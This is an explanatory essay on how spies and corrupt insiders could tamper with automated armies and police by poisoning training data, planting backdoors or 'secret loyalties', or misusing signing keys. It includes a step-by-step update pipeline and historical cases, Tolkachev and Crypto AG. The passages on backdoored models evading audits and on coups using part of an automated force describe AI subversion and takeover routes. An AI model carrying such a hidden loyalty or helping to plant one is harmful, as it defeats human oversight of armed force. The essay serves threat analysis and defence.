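# Espionage and bribery against the engineers who build and update automated armies and police

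## Why automation moves the target from soldiers to engineers

An enforcement system is an automated weapon, patrol, surveillance or targeting system that does work soldiers or police used to do. Nobody can bribe such a machine or persuade it to desert, but engineers train it, contractors maintain it and officials approve its updates. These people can be tempted or pressured through their debts, grievances and families. Intelligence services and criminals have targeted people in comparable jobs for decades. They have run radar designers as agents, bought contractors' passwords and posed as helpful fellow programmers. An insider is someone who uses authorised access against the organisation that granted it. The danger insiders pose to an automated army or police force depends on how hard it is to turn people with access, and on what safeguards limit them once they have turned.

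### From many enforcers to a few engineers

Rulers have always needed many people to enforce their will, and those people could refuse, change sides or take bribes. In 2012 Tom Malinowski, then Washington director of Human Rights Watch, said that the communist plotters who tried to restore the Soviet order in 1991 failed because troops would not fire on their own people. He said Slobodan Milosevic in Serbia, Hosni Mubarak in Egypt and Zine el-Abidine Ben Ali in Tunisia lost power for the same reason. He warned that a dictator with autonomous drones would have "an army that will never refuse an order, no matter how immoral".

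In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that even dictators rely on soldiers, civil servants and workers, and that this spreads power through a society. Machines that could replace all these people would end that reliance. A head of state might openly have them built to obey one person. Someone else might build them with what the three call a secret loyalty, which means they appear to serve the army that bought them and pass the security tests, but act for a hidden master once in service. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson said that American soldiers are loyal to the Constitution and expect their comrades to be loyal too, whereas the loyalties of an automated force would be "up for grabs".

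The last step concerns updates. A machine does whatever its latest training and software make it do, and years of good conduct under the old version count for nothing. A conspirator in a human army has to win over officers one by one, any of whom may report the approach. A conspirator who can alter the training or the software turns every machine that takes the update, without persuading any of them. (Machines have weaknesses of their own. RUSI's *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI* points out that AI systems are open to manipulation too, by means that specialists understand less well than they understand the deceiving of people.)

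The conspirator may not need the whole force. Forethought notes that a few battalions have been enough for past coups when they could keep the others from intervening. Davidson thinks that 10% of an automated army might be enough, provided that the other 90% respond to a constitutional crisis by doing nothing. That figure is a judgement rather than a measurement, and it depends mostly on the other machines standing still, which in turn depends on how someone has programmed them.

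Fewer writers have applied the argument to technical staff. An early article from the World Economic Forum (2016) hinted at it, observing that people who hope for ethical robot soldiers are assuming ethical creators. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on how AI companies use their systems internally, lists people with privileged access and people with "rogue access" among those who could carry out a coup. Forethought says a senior employee or a foreign adversary could create a secret loyalty, but considers an executive of a leading AI company the most likely to do so. That ranking makes sense for a plot led by executives, but a foreign intelligence service with no ally among them has to target more junior staff. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) describes how this might happen. In its scenario, set in 2028, Chinese operatives use trickery rather than bribery to get credentials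 from employees of an American AI company, who never learn that they have helped. The operatives use the access to find out how the company filters its training data, then fill public code repositories with poisoned text that will get past the filters.

In 2026, the US Department of Defense made a related argument about a whole company. It labelled Anthropic, the maker of the AI model Claude, a supply chain risk after the company refused to lift two restrictions on military use, one on lethal autonomous warfare and one on mass surveillance of Americans. In a court filing quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon files first rebuttal to Anthropic lawsuit*, the department's lawyers wrote that Anthropic could disable its technology or alter the model's behaviour "either before or during ongoing warfighting operations".

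The "during" in that phrase can be set aside, because the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) treats it as undisputed that Anthropic cannot reach, alter or shut down a model once the military has deployed it. The "before" cannot, because Anthropic's own *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) places the company's influence over its models' military operation in the period before deployment. Judge Rita Lin found no articulable basis for believing that Anthropic would use that influence for sabotage, and she ruled for the company in August. In September a divided appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation under a different law, as Defense News reported in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The trade association CCIA, in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range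 of Activities* (2026), objected that the majority no longer required a bad motive, so that openly declared contract terms now fall under a law against saboteurs. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed as ongoing in November. The case concerns a company's open refusal and involves no bribed engineer, but a bribed engineer would use the same route that worried the Pentagon, which is influence over a model before it is deployed.

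### Theft and tampering

Banerjee and Aarne use two terms from information security, confidentiality and integrity, to distinguish stealing a system's secrets from changing what the system does. A spy who copies a drone's model weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how an AI model behaves, breaches confidentiality but does not change how the drone works. Banerjee and Aarne divide breaches of integrity into sabotage, which makes the system worse at its job, and subversion, which makes it work for the attacker. Subversion often uses a backdoor, a hidden change that gives whoever made it access or makes the system misbehave on a chosen cue. Their military example is an autonomous weapon that recognises a particular visual marker and does not engage anything carrying it.

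The argument about engineers concerns tampering, while most of the documented cases are thefts. A stolen radar design helps an enemy pilot evade the radar, but it does not let anyone switch the radar off. The thefts are still good evidence of what it took to get an engineer to cooperate and how long the employer took to notice. They provide almost no evidence about whether an altered file would survive review and testing.

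The shortage of known tampering cases is weak evidence that tampering is rare. Banerjee discusses Stuxnet, the malicious program that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges while showing the operators false readings, and says he knows of no other successful operation of the kind. He suspects survivorship bias, since victims have reasons to keep quiet and attackers have no reason to publicise what they did. Theft can also be the first step towards tampering, as when someone copies the rules of a data filter or the secret key that authenticates updates.

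### How an update reaches a machine

Suppose that a fleet of patrol drones keeps mistaking farm trucks for military ones, and the operator orders a fix.

The work starts with a subcontractor's staff, who collect and label pictures of trucks. An engineer, the trainer, then uses the pictures to adjust the model's weights. One labeller could slip in pictures that train the drone to ignore any vehicle with a certain painted mark. The trainer could do the same, or could secretly substitute another set of weights. In ordinary software, a reviewer has some chance of catching a malicious change because it appears as altered lines of code. Banerjee and Aarne explain that poisoned training data instead changes what the model learns, so security tools find no altered line to flag. They cite an experiment by Anthropic researchers in which only 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in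 language models ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (roughly, the number of weights). Those models handled text, and a drone's vision model might need more examples or fewer.

Next a tester tries the new model in simulated and real flights. A corrupt tester cannot alone give the drone a new behaviour, but could pass a model that should fail, or tell a corrupt trainer which situations the trials leave out. Honest testers also have trouble finding backdoors, because they would have to come across the cue that triggers one by chance.

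The Anthropic litigation has put a real hand-over of this kind on the public record. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Claude cannot be patched like conventional software. Anthropic has to train a new model that completely replaces the old one and deliver it to the Pentagon or a main contractor. Cloud providers and the Pentagon then run their own security tests and evaluations. They give the model prompts that resemble real work and compare its behaviour with baselines and human responses before it goes into operational use. Anthropic neither performs nor supervises the evaluation. This is a substantial safeguard against a corrupt trainer, because the people who made the model do not decide whether it goes into use.

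It is less certain how much such testing would catch. The judge remarked that the Pentagon's record contained no explanation of why it would miss hidden biases. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* offers a possible explanation. It reports that simple versions of a secret loyalty, trained into models whose weights are public, already evade black-box auditing, which examines a model only through its inputs and outputs. In April 2025, Forethought had judged that slipping a secret loyalty into a prominent system unnoticed would be very difficult because it took so much technical work, but expected the difficulty to shrink as AI took over AI research and fewer people watched the process. The two findings are compatible, because someone who builds a proof of concept in a public model does not have to get it past their colleagues.

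After a model passes its trials, a build system, the computers that turn source code or a trained model into the shipped file, packages the model's weights with the flight software. The engineer who runs the build system could add something at this point, after the reviewers have read the source code and perhaps after the testers have finished. A second team can check for this by building the file independently and comparing the two results bit for bit. Another remedy is to repeat the trials on the finished file.

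The next step is signing, which has its own heading below. The person who matters here is the release signer, because the machines in service accept only updates with a valid signature, and no update gets one without the signer's approval.

Distribution involves more people than any other step but gives them the least power. The administrator of an update server or a field technician could withhold the new file or offer the drone an old one with a known flaw, but neither could change a file's contents without invalidating its signature. The drone installs a file only if the signature is valid and the version number is higher than that of the software it already runs. A technician might bypass these checks by replacing the chip that holds the checking software, but only one drone at a time. The subcontractor who supplies that chip, or the programmer who writes the checking software, could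 bypass them for the whole fleet at the factory.

Congress had a similar path in mind in 2010, when it wrote one of the two laws that the Pentagon later used against Anthropic. The statute, which the district court quotes, defines supply chain risk as the danger that an adversary may subvert a national security system at any stage from design and manufacturing to distribution, installation and maintenance.

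### What a signature proves

A digital signature lets a machine recognise an approved file without trusting the route by which the file arrived. The signer's computer first reduces the file to a fingerprint, a number of fixed length that comes out differently if even one bit of the file changes. It then combines the fingerprint with the signing key, the secret number that produces the signature. In RSA, a widely used scheme, and leaving out some padding, the signature of a fingerprint *h* is

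*s* = *h*^*d* mod *n*

where *d* is the signing key and "mod *n*" means the remainder after division by *n*. The maker builds *n* and a second number *e* into every drone. These are public, and nobody has a practical way of working out *d* from them if *n* is large enough. On receiving an update the drone computes *s*^*e* mod *n*, which gives back *h* if the signature is genuine, and compares the result with a fingerprint it has taken of the file itself. If the two match, the file is exactly the one that the holder of *d* signed.

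The signature check shows only whose key signed a file, not who used the key or what the file does. A model with a backdoor will pass if the release signer approved it in good faith. Because a stolen key would produce valid signatures, a careful organisation keeps the key inside a tamper-resistant device that computes signatures but never releases the key. A corrupt release signer can then misuse the key at work but cannot take it home or sell it.

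A release signer acting alone could sign a file that no tester has seen, but someone would first have to make a malicious file. A trainer can make the file but not sign it, and has to hope that everyone further along approves it without noticing. An attacker can therefore recruit both, or recruit only the trainer and rely on honest, busy colleagues to miss the tampering. The second option is cheaper and leaves fewer witnesses. To guard against a corrupt signer, organisations can use a two-person rule, which requires a second qualified person to be present or give approval for any critical act, or threshold signing, which requires a set number of key holders to sign, say three of five. Neither helps if all the signers are honest and the tampering took place during training.

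### The people who remain

An automated army still needs operators, mechanics and commanders. One may fairly object that this workforce could be nearly as large as the army it replaced, and as hard to corrupt wholesale. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) argues that even an autonomous weapon that has escaped human control depends on fuel, ammunition and maintenance, and can do only so much damage before they run out. By the US Air Force's count, keeping a single Predator drone in the air for 24 hours took about 168 people, and the larger Global Hawk took 300, against fewer than 100 for an F-16 mission. The comparison favors the F-16, which stays up for a few hours at most, but 168 people is still a lot for one drone.

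The relevant number, though, is how many people can change the behaviour of the whole fleet, not how many work on it. A mechanic can ground or wreck a Predator, but fuelling and arming one aircraft gives nobody a way to change how all the others behave. That takes access to the training data, the build system, the signing key or the checking software. The Air Force's figures cover flight operations and don't show how many people have that access, though the number is presumably much smaller.

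The objection still has considerable force against an open seizure of power. Mechanics who see their drones surrounding a parliament can stop refuelling them, which leaves the plotters only until the fuel runs out. But concealed tampering requires nothing from the remaining staff beyond their usual work. If the drones have been trained to ignore vehicles with a painted mark, the mechanics will keep fuelling them and the commanders will keep sending them out, because nothing seems wrong.

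The more machines take the same update, the more of them one corrupt engineer can compromise. Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several providers, and *a research agenda for secret loyalties* recommends strict rules on who may access the training process, with no exemption for executives. Buying from several providers helps only if they are independent of one another. If two drone makers build on the same company's model or buy the same chip, an insider at that supplier could compromise both makers' drones. Forethought also thinks that a company with a large technical lead could become the main source of AI for building military systems.

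The Pentagon needs its contractors to grant it intellectual property rights so that it can modify and upgrade military AI systems with or without their help, according to *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (Business Law Today, 2026). Such rights would make it less dependent on any one firm's engineers, but they would also give a second group of people, in government or at a rival contractor, the means to alter the same machines.

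## Adolf Tolkachev, the Soviet radar engineer who worked for the CIA

Adolf Tolkachev, who designed radars for Soviet fighter aircraft, passed secrets to the CIA from 1978 to 1985, even though the Soviet Union shot spies, opened letters and had foreign diplomats followed around Moscow. He was a volunteer, meaning that he approached the CIA first, rather than a recruit, whom the agency would have approached. He stole secrets by copying documents, and nothing suggests that he ever altered a radar.

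Barry Royden wrote the CIA's own published study of the case, *Tolkachev, A Worthy Successor to Penkovsky* (2003), after four decades at the agency. The journalist David Hoffman later drew on 944 pages of declassified CIA files for his book *The Billion Dollar Spy*. The CIA blacked out passages before releasing the files but did not review his manuscript, as Hoffman notes in *Documents*. The two accounts agree on most points, but both rest largely on the agency's records, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it would be if their sources were independent.

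### Seven approaches in fourteen months

Tolkachev had spent his whole career at a Moscow radar institute that later took the name Phazotron. He called himself a leading systems designer, held a top-secret clearance and shared an open office with 24 other people. He had no obvious money troubles for a foreign service to exploit. With a 40% "secrecy bonus" he earned about 350 rubles a month, compared with an average Soviet salary of around 120. His wife Natasha, an antenna specialist at the same institute, earned about the same as he did.

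In January 1977 Tolkachev walked up to a man at a petrol station that diplomats used, asked whether he was American and left a note on the car seat. The man happened to be the head of the CIA's Moscow station, but CIA headquarters told him not to reply. The KGB regularly sent out false volunteers, known as dangles, to identify CIA officers and get them expelled, and the incoming Secretary of State was about to visit Moscow. Tolkachev tried three more times by May and got no answer.

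In December Tolkachev gave a shopper whose car had American plates a letter containing two typed pages on the electronics of a Soviet aircraft. CIA headquarters again refused to contact him. In February 1978 the Pentagon happened to ask the CIA for intelligence on the same subject. Tolkachev, still afraid to put his full details on paper, approached a sixth time with a note that gave all but two digits of his phone number. He stood at a bus stop holding the missing digits on two pieces of plywood. This time headquarters agreed to contact him. His wife answered two of the calls, and on 1 March he handed over 11 more pages, with his name and address, and warned that he would give up if nobody responded. A CIA officer, John Guilsher, reached him by phone four days later. They first met on New Year's Day 1979.

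Tolkachev volunteered to spy for the CIA, and the agency's caution was the main obstacle he faced. The KGB was partly responsible for that caution. According to Hoffman, the CIA had avoided recruiting in Moscow because an approach was too dangerous for the Soviet citizen, so Soviet policing did deter recruiters. The KGB also used dangles, or fake volunteers, which made the CIA wary enough that it nearly turned Tolkachev away despite his persistence.

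### A political motive and a president's salary

Stalin's police had executed Natasha's mother and sent her father to a labour camp. Tolkachev told his case officers that this was a key reason for his decision, and he also cited the dissidents Andrei Sakharov and Alexander Solzhenitsyn. He had first thought of writing protest leaflets, but dropped the idea because anyone with his clearance who came under the slightest suspicion would be, in his words, "totally isolated or liquidated". According to Hoffman's *What Made This Man Betray His Country* (2015), an excerpt from the book, he saw another way after a Soviet pilot, Viktor Belenko, flew a MiG-25 fighter to Japan in 1976. The authorities ordered Phazotron to redesign the aircraft's radar, and Tolkachev realised that the papers in his desk could do far more damage than a leaflet.

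Tolkachev also bargained hard over pay. In April 1979 he asked for a sum "in six figures". When the CIA approved rubles worth almost $100,000, he replied that he had meant six zeros. He later admitted that this was unrealistic and said he wanted the money as proof that the agency valued his work. In May 1980 they settled on a salary for 1979 equal to the US president's, and more for each later year. The CIA held most of it in an account for him at 8.75% interest. He then asked for the interest in rubles at the black-market rate, which he calculated would bring him more than four times as much, and the CIA agreed. By the end of 1983 the account held over a million dollars.

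Royden accepts that Tolkachev wanted recognition more than riches, but points out that he bought a car and apparently a country house after saying he had no real desire for either. Many of his other requests were for small things, such as rock music and drafting pens for his son, medicines, and foreign razor blades. He started spying for political reasons, but the pay, and the sense of importance it gave him, probably helped to keep him going.

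In December 1982 Tolkachev asked for a large cash reserve so that he could bribe any colleague who caught him taking secret papers home. The CIA disliked the idea and dropped it.

### What the material was worth

Military officials told the CIA in 1979 that Tolkachev's documents had saved them up to five years of research and development. The Air Force reversed its plans for a multimillion-dollar electronics package on one of its newest fighters. The best-known estimate, from the Air Force, is about $2 billion saved, though Nicholas Dujmovic's review of *The Billion Dollar Spy* (2016), in a CIA journal, dates it to 1980 in one place and 1982 in another. R. Norris Keeler, in *Verifying Tolkachev*, puts the saving in procurement at more than $1 billion. These estimates came from the people who used the material, so the exact sum deserves little weight. The Air Force's decision to act on the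 material is better evidence of its value. Keeler, who observed the checking, describes an officer who built hardware from the stolen blueprints in a laboratory at his home, under armed guard, and then changed weapons contracts because of what he found.

Benjamin Fischer, a former CIA historian, has argued that the Tolkachev case was a KGB hoax. The best evidence against him is a record of a Politburo meeting on 25 September 1986, published by the National Security Archive (2016), a research group at George Washington University. In it, the head of the KGB tells Mikhail Gorbachev that Tolkachev was executed the day before and had given the enemy very important military secrets. Gorbachev remarks that Tolkachev was caught with two million rubles. If Fischer were right, the KGB would have had to keep up the hoax in a private meeting with Soviet leaders, after it had served its purpose.

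### Passes, sign-out cards and the lunch break

Until December 1979 the institute's staff could borrow any number of secret documents from its library as long as they returned them by the end of the day. Tolkachev put them under his coat at lunchtime, walked 20 minutes to his empty flat, clamped a Pentax camera to the back of a chair and photographed them. He delivered more than 150 rolls of film in two meetings that autumn and winter.

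The institute then began to require borrowers to leave their building passes at the library. Nobody could leave the building without a pass, so Tolkachev had to photograph documents in the men's toilet with miniature cameras the CIA had made for him. The institute dropped the rule after about two months because women, who made up most of the staff, complained that they could not go shopping at lunchtime, when the library was closed and they could not collect their passes. In June 1980 Tolkachev handed over almost 200 rolls of film, the most he ever delivered at one meeting.

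Tolkachev most feared the library card that listed every document he had signed out. Many had nothing to do with his work, and he expected the card to identify him as soon as the KGB suspected a leak. The CIA forged a clean card, and he swapped it for the original in March 1981. The building pass was harder to forge because the CIA kept getting the colour of the cover wrong. When the institute brought back the pass rule later that year, Tolkachev sometimes got his pass back by saying that his boss was still reading the documents, then took them home. By December 1982 he had successfully used a forged pass, but the institute had just introduced a new design that made it useless. The institute had also begun to require a signed slip from anyone leaving during working hours, except to go home for lunch.

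These rules reduced the theft. In the spring of 1983 he was delivering a dozen or so rolls of film at a time, but in 1984 he delivered fewer than 100 frames at each of two meetings, along with handwritten notes. The drop was partly due to the CIA, which refused to replace his Pentax after he destroyed it in a panic. The institute's controls did not stop him completely because they checked papers and passes, and a senior designer could still borrow the papers legitimately and give a believable excuse for keeping them.

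In April 1983, security staff asked for a list of everyone with access to information on a fighter's target-recognition system. Tolkachev, who had passed details of the system to the CIA a month earlier, panicked. He drove to the country and burned his equipment, and for several days he put a poison pill under his tongue whenever his boss sent for him. He was not arrested at that time. The list was a reasonable start, but it could not by itself distinguish the spy from colleagues with the same legitimate access.

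KGB officers outside the institute also failed to notice Tolkachev's spying. Someone, presumably the Soviet authorities, opened the first three letters he posted to the CIA but missed the secret writing in them. To avoid being followed, CIA officers left the US embassy in disguise, or jumped from a moving car while the driver raised a pop-up dummy in the empty seat. By Hoffman's count, they met Tolkachev 21 times in six years without the KGB detecting him.

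Hoffman writes that Tolkachev's wife, Natasha, found him out in 1981. She discovered the camera in a drawer, guessed what it was for and made him promise to stop, but he did not. Royden says that she never knew. Hoffman's account is more reliable here, because he spoke to members of the family, while the CIA had only Tolkachev's word. If he is right, the severity of the punishment worked against the state, because it gave Natasha a strong reason to keep quiet. She feared that the KGB would destroy her family as it had destroyed her parents'.

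Tolkachev knew he would be executed if the KGB caught him. He waited years, until his son was older, before he began spying, and he asked the CIA for a suicide pill within months of their first meeting. Fear made him careful but did not stop him. When a case officer told him that one of his tricks was dangerous, he laughed and said that everything was dangerous.

### The former CIA officer who gave him away

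The CIA briefed Edward Lee Howard, a new officer, on Tolkachev's case in early 1983 to prepare him for a posting to Moscow. That April it fired him after he failed a series of polygraph tests. Howard drank heavily and made harassing phone calls to the agency's Moscow chief. Vitaly Yurchenko, a KGB colonel who defected in August 1985, said that a former CIA officer had met the KGB in Austria in September 1984. The Americans quickly worked out that Yurchenko meant Howard. Washingtonian's *The Amazing Story of the Russian Defector Who Changed His Mind* (2018) recounts that Yurchenko revealed two traitors in American intelligence in the first hours of questioning.

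Howard fled to the Soviet Union and denied betraying Tolkachev, but Royden sees little doubt that he did. A second CIA officer, Aldrich Ames, gave the KGB Tolkachev's name after volunteering to spy for it in 1985, so the operation would not have lasted much longer in any case.

Royden could not date the arrest precisely. A photograph published by WILL, an Illinois public broadcaster, and dated 9 June 1985 shows Tolkachev leaving his car at a roadblock. On 13 June the window of his flat was open, the signal that he was ready to meet, and more than a dozen KGB men seized the CIA officer who came. If the photograph's date is right, the KGB had arranged the signal. A military tribunal tried Tolkachev for treason, and the state executed him on 24 September 1986.

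Tolkachev was betrayed from the American side, by a man who would remember what he had learned even if the CIA withdrew his access. Soviet controls had slowed Tolkachev down for years without identifying him. One case cannot show how many other engineers the death penalty deterred, because those who considered spying and decided against it left no files.

Passes and sign-out cards would have done little to prevent tampering, because an engineer could plant a fault in a radar without carrying anything out of the building. He would have had to get the fault past design reviews and test flights.

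### Treason trials in Russia today

Russia still uses treason prosecutions to police its weapons and space scientists. In July 2026 a Moscow judge ordered a space researcher detained on treason charges. The Moscow Times' *Moscow Judge Orders Detention of Space Researcher on Treason Allegations* (2026) describes the case as one of a string of such cases. RFE/RL's *По делу о госизмене арестован, вероятно, сотрудник ЦНИИмаш*, which appears to cover the same case, reports that the accused is probably a physicist at TsNIIMash, a state rocket institute.

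TsNIIMash had already lost an engineer to a treason conviction. In 2016 a court sentenced Vladimir Lapygin, who was in his late 70s, to seven years in prison. Two years earlier he had received a medal for his services to the economy and defence. Space War's *Russia jails space engineer for 7 years for treason* (2016) reports that a court spokesman would say only that the whole case was "top secret".

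Secrecy on that scale makes it impossible for outsiders to judge whether Lapygin betrayed anything. It must also make the warning less clear to his colleagues, who know that he went to prison but may not know which conversation or document he was imprisoned for. Their safest response is to avoid foreign colleagues and publish less, and a talented student might sensibly choose another field. The harm is hard to measure, but it falls on the research that the trials are supposed to protect. The trials may also create grievances that lead to spying decades later. Tolkachev's grievance began with the arrest of his wife's parents in the 1930s, some forty years before he walked up to the car at the petrol station.

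## Crypto AG, the supplier whose machines were rigged for two spy agencies

Crypto AG was a Swiss company that sold cipher machines, mostly to governments and armies. These machines scramble messages so that only someone with the right key can read them. From 1970 the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, secretly owned the company and weakened its designs so that they could read customers' messages. Their purpose was still to steal secrets, but they tampered with a product before it left the factory, whereas Tolkachev only copied documents.

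Dobson, Dymydiuk and Mainwaring report in *Operation Rubicon* that more than sixty countries bought the machines. Buyers included Iran, Egypt, Argentina, Italy and the Vatican. At its height, the company was the preferred supplier to 80 to 90% of the world market, according to Crypto Museum's *Operation RUBICON*, the most detailed public account.

Most of what outsiders know about the operation comes from a leak. In February 2020 the Washington Post, the German broadcaster ZDF and Swiss television published a joint investigation, which DW's *How did US and Germany spy on world leaders?* (2020) summarises. The reporters had obtained a 96-page CIA history and an oral history compiled by German intelligence officers, as the National Security Archive notes. Two researchers from Crypto Museum gave them technical advice. GPDel, the Swiss parliamentary delegation that oversees the intelligence services,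 then got its own copy of the CIA history. GPDel's *Fall Crypto AG* (2020) accepts the history as authentic but warns that it is often imprecise, and sometimes wrong, about events in Switzerland. The CIA history's figures for the operation's success also come from people with an interest in that success.

### From a friendship to a sale

Boris Hagelin, the Swedish engineer who founded Crypto AG, met the American codebreaker William Friedman in 1937, and they stayed friends for about thirty years. Hagelin made his fortune when the US Army adopted one of his machines during the Second World War. After the war, most countries used Hagelin equipment, and the Americans could read the messages it encrypted. Friedman saw that they would not be able to read messages encrypted with Hagelin's next model, the CX-52.

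In January 1950 Friedman proposed that Hagelin sell only machines the Americans could break, in return for $700,000 and help in moving his family to the United States. As with Tolkachev, the Americans hesitated, and a committee rejected the proposal because its members did not trust Hagelin. He went home and acted as though they had accepted it, sending the Americans details of his customers and, in 1952, a nearly finished CX-52. The leaked CIA history calls this arrangement a "handshake deal". Letters and papers from Friedman's collection, which the US National Security Agency (NSA) released in 2014 with heavy redactions, had already suggested such an understanding.

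Hagelin agreed readily to the bargain but did not always keep it. In 1957, as unsold stock piled up, he secretly sold 347 CX machines to countries that were not supposed to have them. The CIA put the arrangement in writing in 1960. It paid him $600,000 for lost sales and $75,000 a year as a consultant, and he agreed to restrict what he sold outside NATO, Sweden and Switzerland.

French and German codebreakers offered to buy Crypto AG in 1967, and Hagelin told his CIA case officer. After three years of haggling, the Americans shut out the French. The BND bought the company on 4 June 1970 for 25 million Swiss francs, about $7 million, and gave the CIA a half share eight days later. A Liechtenstein law firm and a German trustee hid the owners' names, even from Hagelin's son, and Siemens agreed to pose as the owner if anyone asked.

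Intelligence agencies can buy a supplier instead of recruiting its employees, and in this case buying was cheap. The agencies got the whole company for less than seven times what the CIA set aside for Tolkachev, a single engineer, and the BND used the company's profits to finance other operations. An owner doesn't need to find an engineer with debts or a grievance. It can appoint managers who tell the engineers which design to use, and an engineer who obeys has not knowingly betrayed anyone. According to the CIA history, by 1977 the NSA was reading about 57% of the enciphered messages it intercepted. It estimated that the share would have been 29% or less without Crypto AG.

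### How the weakness entered the machines

In its early years, the operation mainly kept good machines away from certain countries. That changed in the mid-1960s, when the company began to replace mechanical wheels with electronics. It had hardly anyone who could design the electronics, and the NSA offered to design them.

A typical electronic cipher machine uses a secret key to generate a long stream of bits and adds the stream to the message. If *m* is a bit of the message and *k* the matching bit of the stream, the machine transmits

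*c* = *m* + *k* (mod 2)

and the receiver, whose machine generates the same stream from the same key, adds *k* again to recover *m*. The stream comes from shift registers, rows of memory cells whose contents move along one place at each step. The machine fills the empty cell with the sum of the bits in certain other cells. The designer's choice of cells, and of how to combine several registers, determines how hard the stream is to predict. Peter Jenks, an NSA mathematician, found a way to make a stream that looked random but that the NSA could work out with enough computing power.

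The backdoor was a weaker algorithm than the customer believed he was buying, except in a voice encryptor that concealed the key at the start of each transmission. None of the machines had a hidden transmitter or secret switch for a customer to find. The NSA and the CIA also agreed to rewrite the instruction manuals so that different customers would get different ideas of how to use a machine securely.

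NSA mathematicians wrote the American designs. A CIA cover company called Intercom Associates passed them to Crypto AG, or to the American firm Motorola, which built some of the machines. The German cipher authority influenced Crypto AG through Siemens, which supplied an advisory board. When Crypto AG's engineers produced a sound algorithm of their own, managers told them that an outside version would replace it. The engineers could usually see that the replacement was weaker. Motorola's chief executive learned that American intelligence supplied the designs, but the agencies let him believe that Siemens owned Crypto AG.

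None of the published accounts gives a total for the people at Crypto AG who knew of the American or German role. Dobson and colleagues write of a select few, and GPDel says that individual members of the management knew who the owners were. Crypto Museum describes about eight people at the firm, across a quarter of a century, who knew. The real figure was probably somewhat higher, but even twice as many would be few for a company whose new building housed 180 employees in 1966.

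That number was small partly because so much of the work happened outside the company. The NSA and its German counterpart had mathematicians to devise the weaknesses, computers to exploit them and officers to handle the cover story. A criminal gang, or plotters in a defence ministry, would have to find more of that talent inside the supplier.

### Engineers who repaired the flaws

NSA staff who visited the factory in August 1970 noticed that its engineers would make improvements for almost any customer who asked, and correctly expected this to cause trouble. Employees who did their jobs well were the greatest danger to the operation in its first decade.

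Peter Frutiger, the head of research and development, repaired one machine's algorithm in 1974 after the Austrians and Yugoslavs found a weakness that the Germans had put there. He then gave the Syrian army a secure version of a voice encryptor, and the NSA could no longer read the army's traffic. The CIA considered him disloyal. The chief executive, Heinz Wagner, fired him in March 1977, against the wishes of the NSA and CIA, who feared what an angry former employee might say.

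Frutiger may not have been an unwitting colleague. In 2020 he told a Swiss newspaper that he had known about the operation and cooperated with it, and that he had left by his own choice because his conscience troubled him. The minutes of a 1975 meeting at Motorola give his account some support, since they list him alongside NSA and CIA officers.

Jürg Spörndli did not know that Crypto AG's machines were rigged. When Egypt complained about a teleprinter encryptor in 1978, he designed a repair that made it unbreakable. The NSA had prepared a repair that only looked secure, and after an internal argument the company delivered the NSA's version. In February 1979, Spörndli discovered that 100 characters of known text were enough to break the HC-500 series, the company's flagship. Anyone who knows part of a message can add it to the encrypted transmission to recover that part of the key stream,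 and may then be able to work out the rest of the stream. More than 1,700 of the machines were already in use. The NSA had to supply a stronger algorithm, which its own codebreakers then found considerably harder to break.

Mengia Caflisch, an engineer whom Wagner hired in 1978, also broke the repaired HC-500. She designed a data encryptor that the NSA could not read. By the time the agency had made a chip to weaken it, 50 secure units were too far along the production line to stop. The partners allowed their sale because the buyers were banks. In December that year, two NSA officials flew to Frankfurt with a repair for a machine the Yugoslavs had broken and learned that Crypto AG's staff had already given the customer their own repair.

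These engineers reduced some of the agencies' access and forced them to spend more on computing, but they did not end the operation. At most companies, an honest engineer who finds a backdoor can expect help from an honest boss. At Crypto AG, the boss represented the owners who had ordered the weakness, so an engineer's report mainly warned those owners, who had reason to see the honest staff as the ones abusing their access.

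The owners eventually decided to hire someone the engineers would trust. The operation needed very few people, but finding the right one took about three years. The first research head they appointed who knew the secret, a man codenamed REX, could not bear the strain of fending off customers and colleagues, began to drink heavily and lost his job. With the help of Swedish intelligence they then recruited Kjell-Ove Widman, a Swedish professor of mathematics, who worked as the company's scientific adviser for 15 years and reported directly to the chief executive. He rewrote his colleagues' secure algorithms so that the agencies could break them. The hardest part of his job was explaining to those colleagues why this was necessary. His conditions included the right to share the technical secrets with Sweden and to refuse to rig machines for particular customers.

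### Hans Bühler's nine months in Iran

Hans Bühler, one of Crypto AG's best salesmen, flew to Tehran in March 1992 for what he expected to be a six-day trip. The Iranian authorities arrested him for spying, bribery, illegal contacts and drinking alcohol. According to Crypto Museum's *Hans Bühler*, they never mentioned rigged machines. The CIA later concluded that they had probably seized him as a bargaining chip for an Iranian under arrest in Switzerland. The Iranians interrogated him three times a day for nine months, and what he told them about his Iranian contacts led to another 15 arrests.

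Iran set bail at $1 million. The CIA agreed to pay half, but the White House refused, and the BND secretly paid the whole sum. Bühler came home in January 1993, badly shaken and convinced that the company had not fought for him. He began telling the press that its machines had backdoors. The company dismissed him in March, again over the objections of the agencies, which wanted to keep him close. A week later he called a phone number that a journalist had slipped into his pocket at the airport and reached Peter Frutiger.

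Frutiger had already gone to the Swiss federal police after his own dismissal in 1977, but they reached no firm conclusion. This time the police questioned Bühler and 20 other people connected with the firm. GPDel reports that only two of them could describe any rigging, while the rest had heard rumours. One engineer with 27 years at the company said he had proof but could not produce it because of his confidentiality agreement. The police never established who the owners were.

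Swiss foreign intelligence had known since the autumn of 1993 that foreign services were behind the company, but told the police it had no sign of this. GPDel found that the police had done their work properly and that no politician had obstructed them. According to the leaked files, however, a Swiss official assured the CIA that he could make sure any investigation would find no manipulation. Both accounts may be accurate, since nobody needed to obstruct police who didn't know that foreign services were involved.

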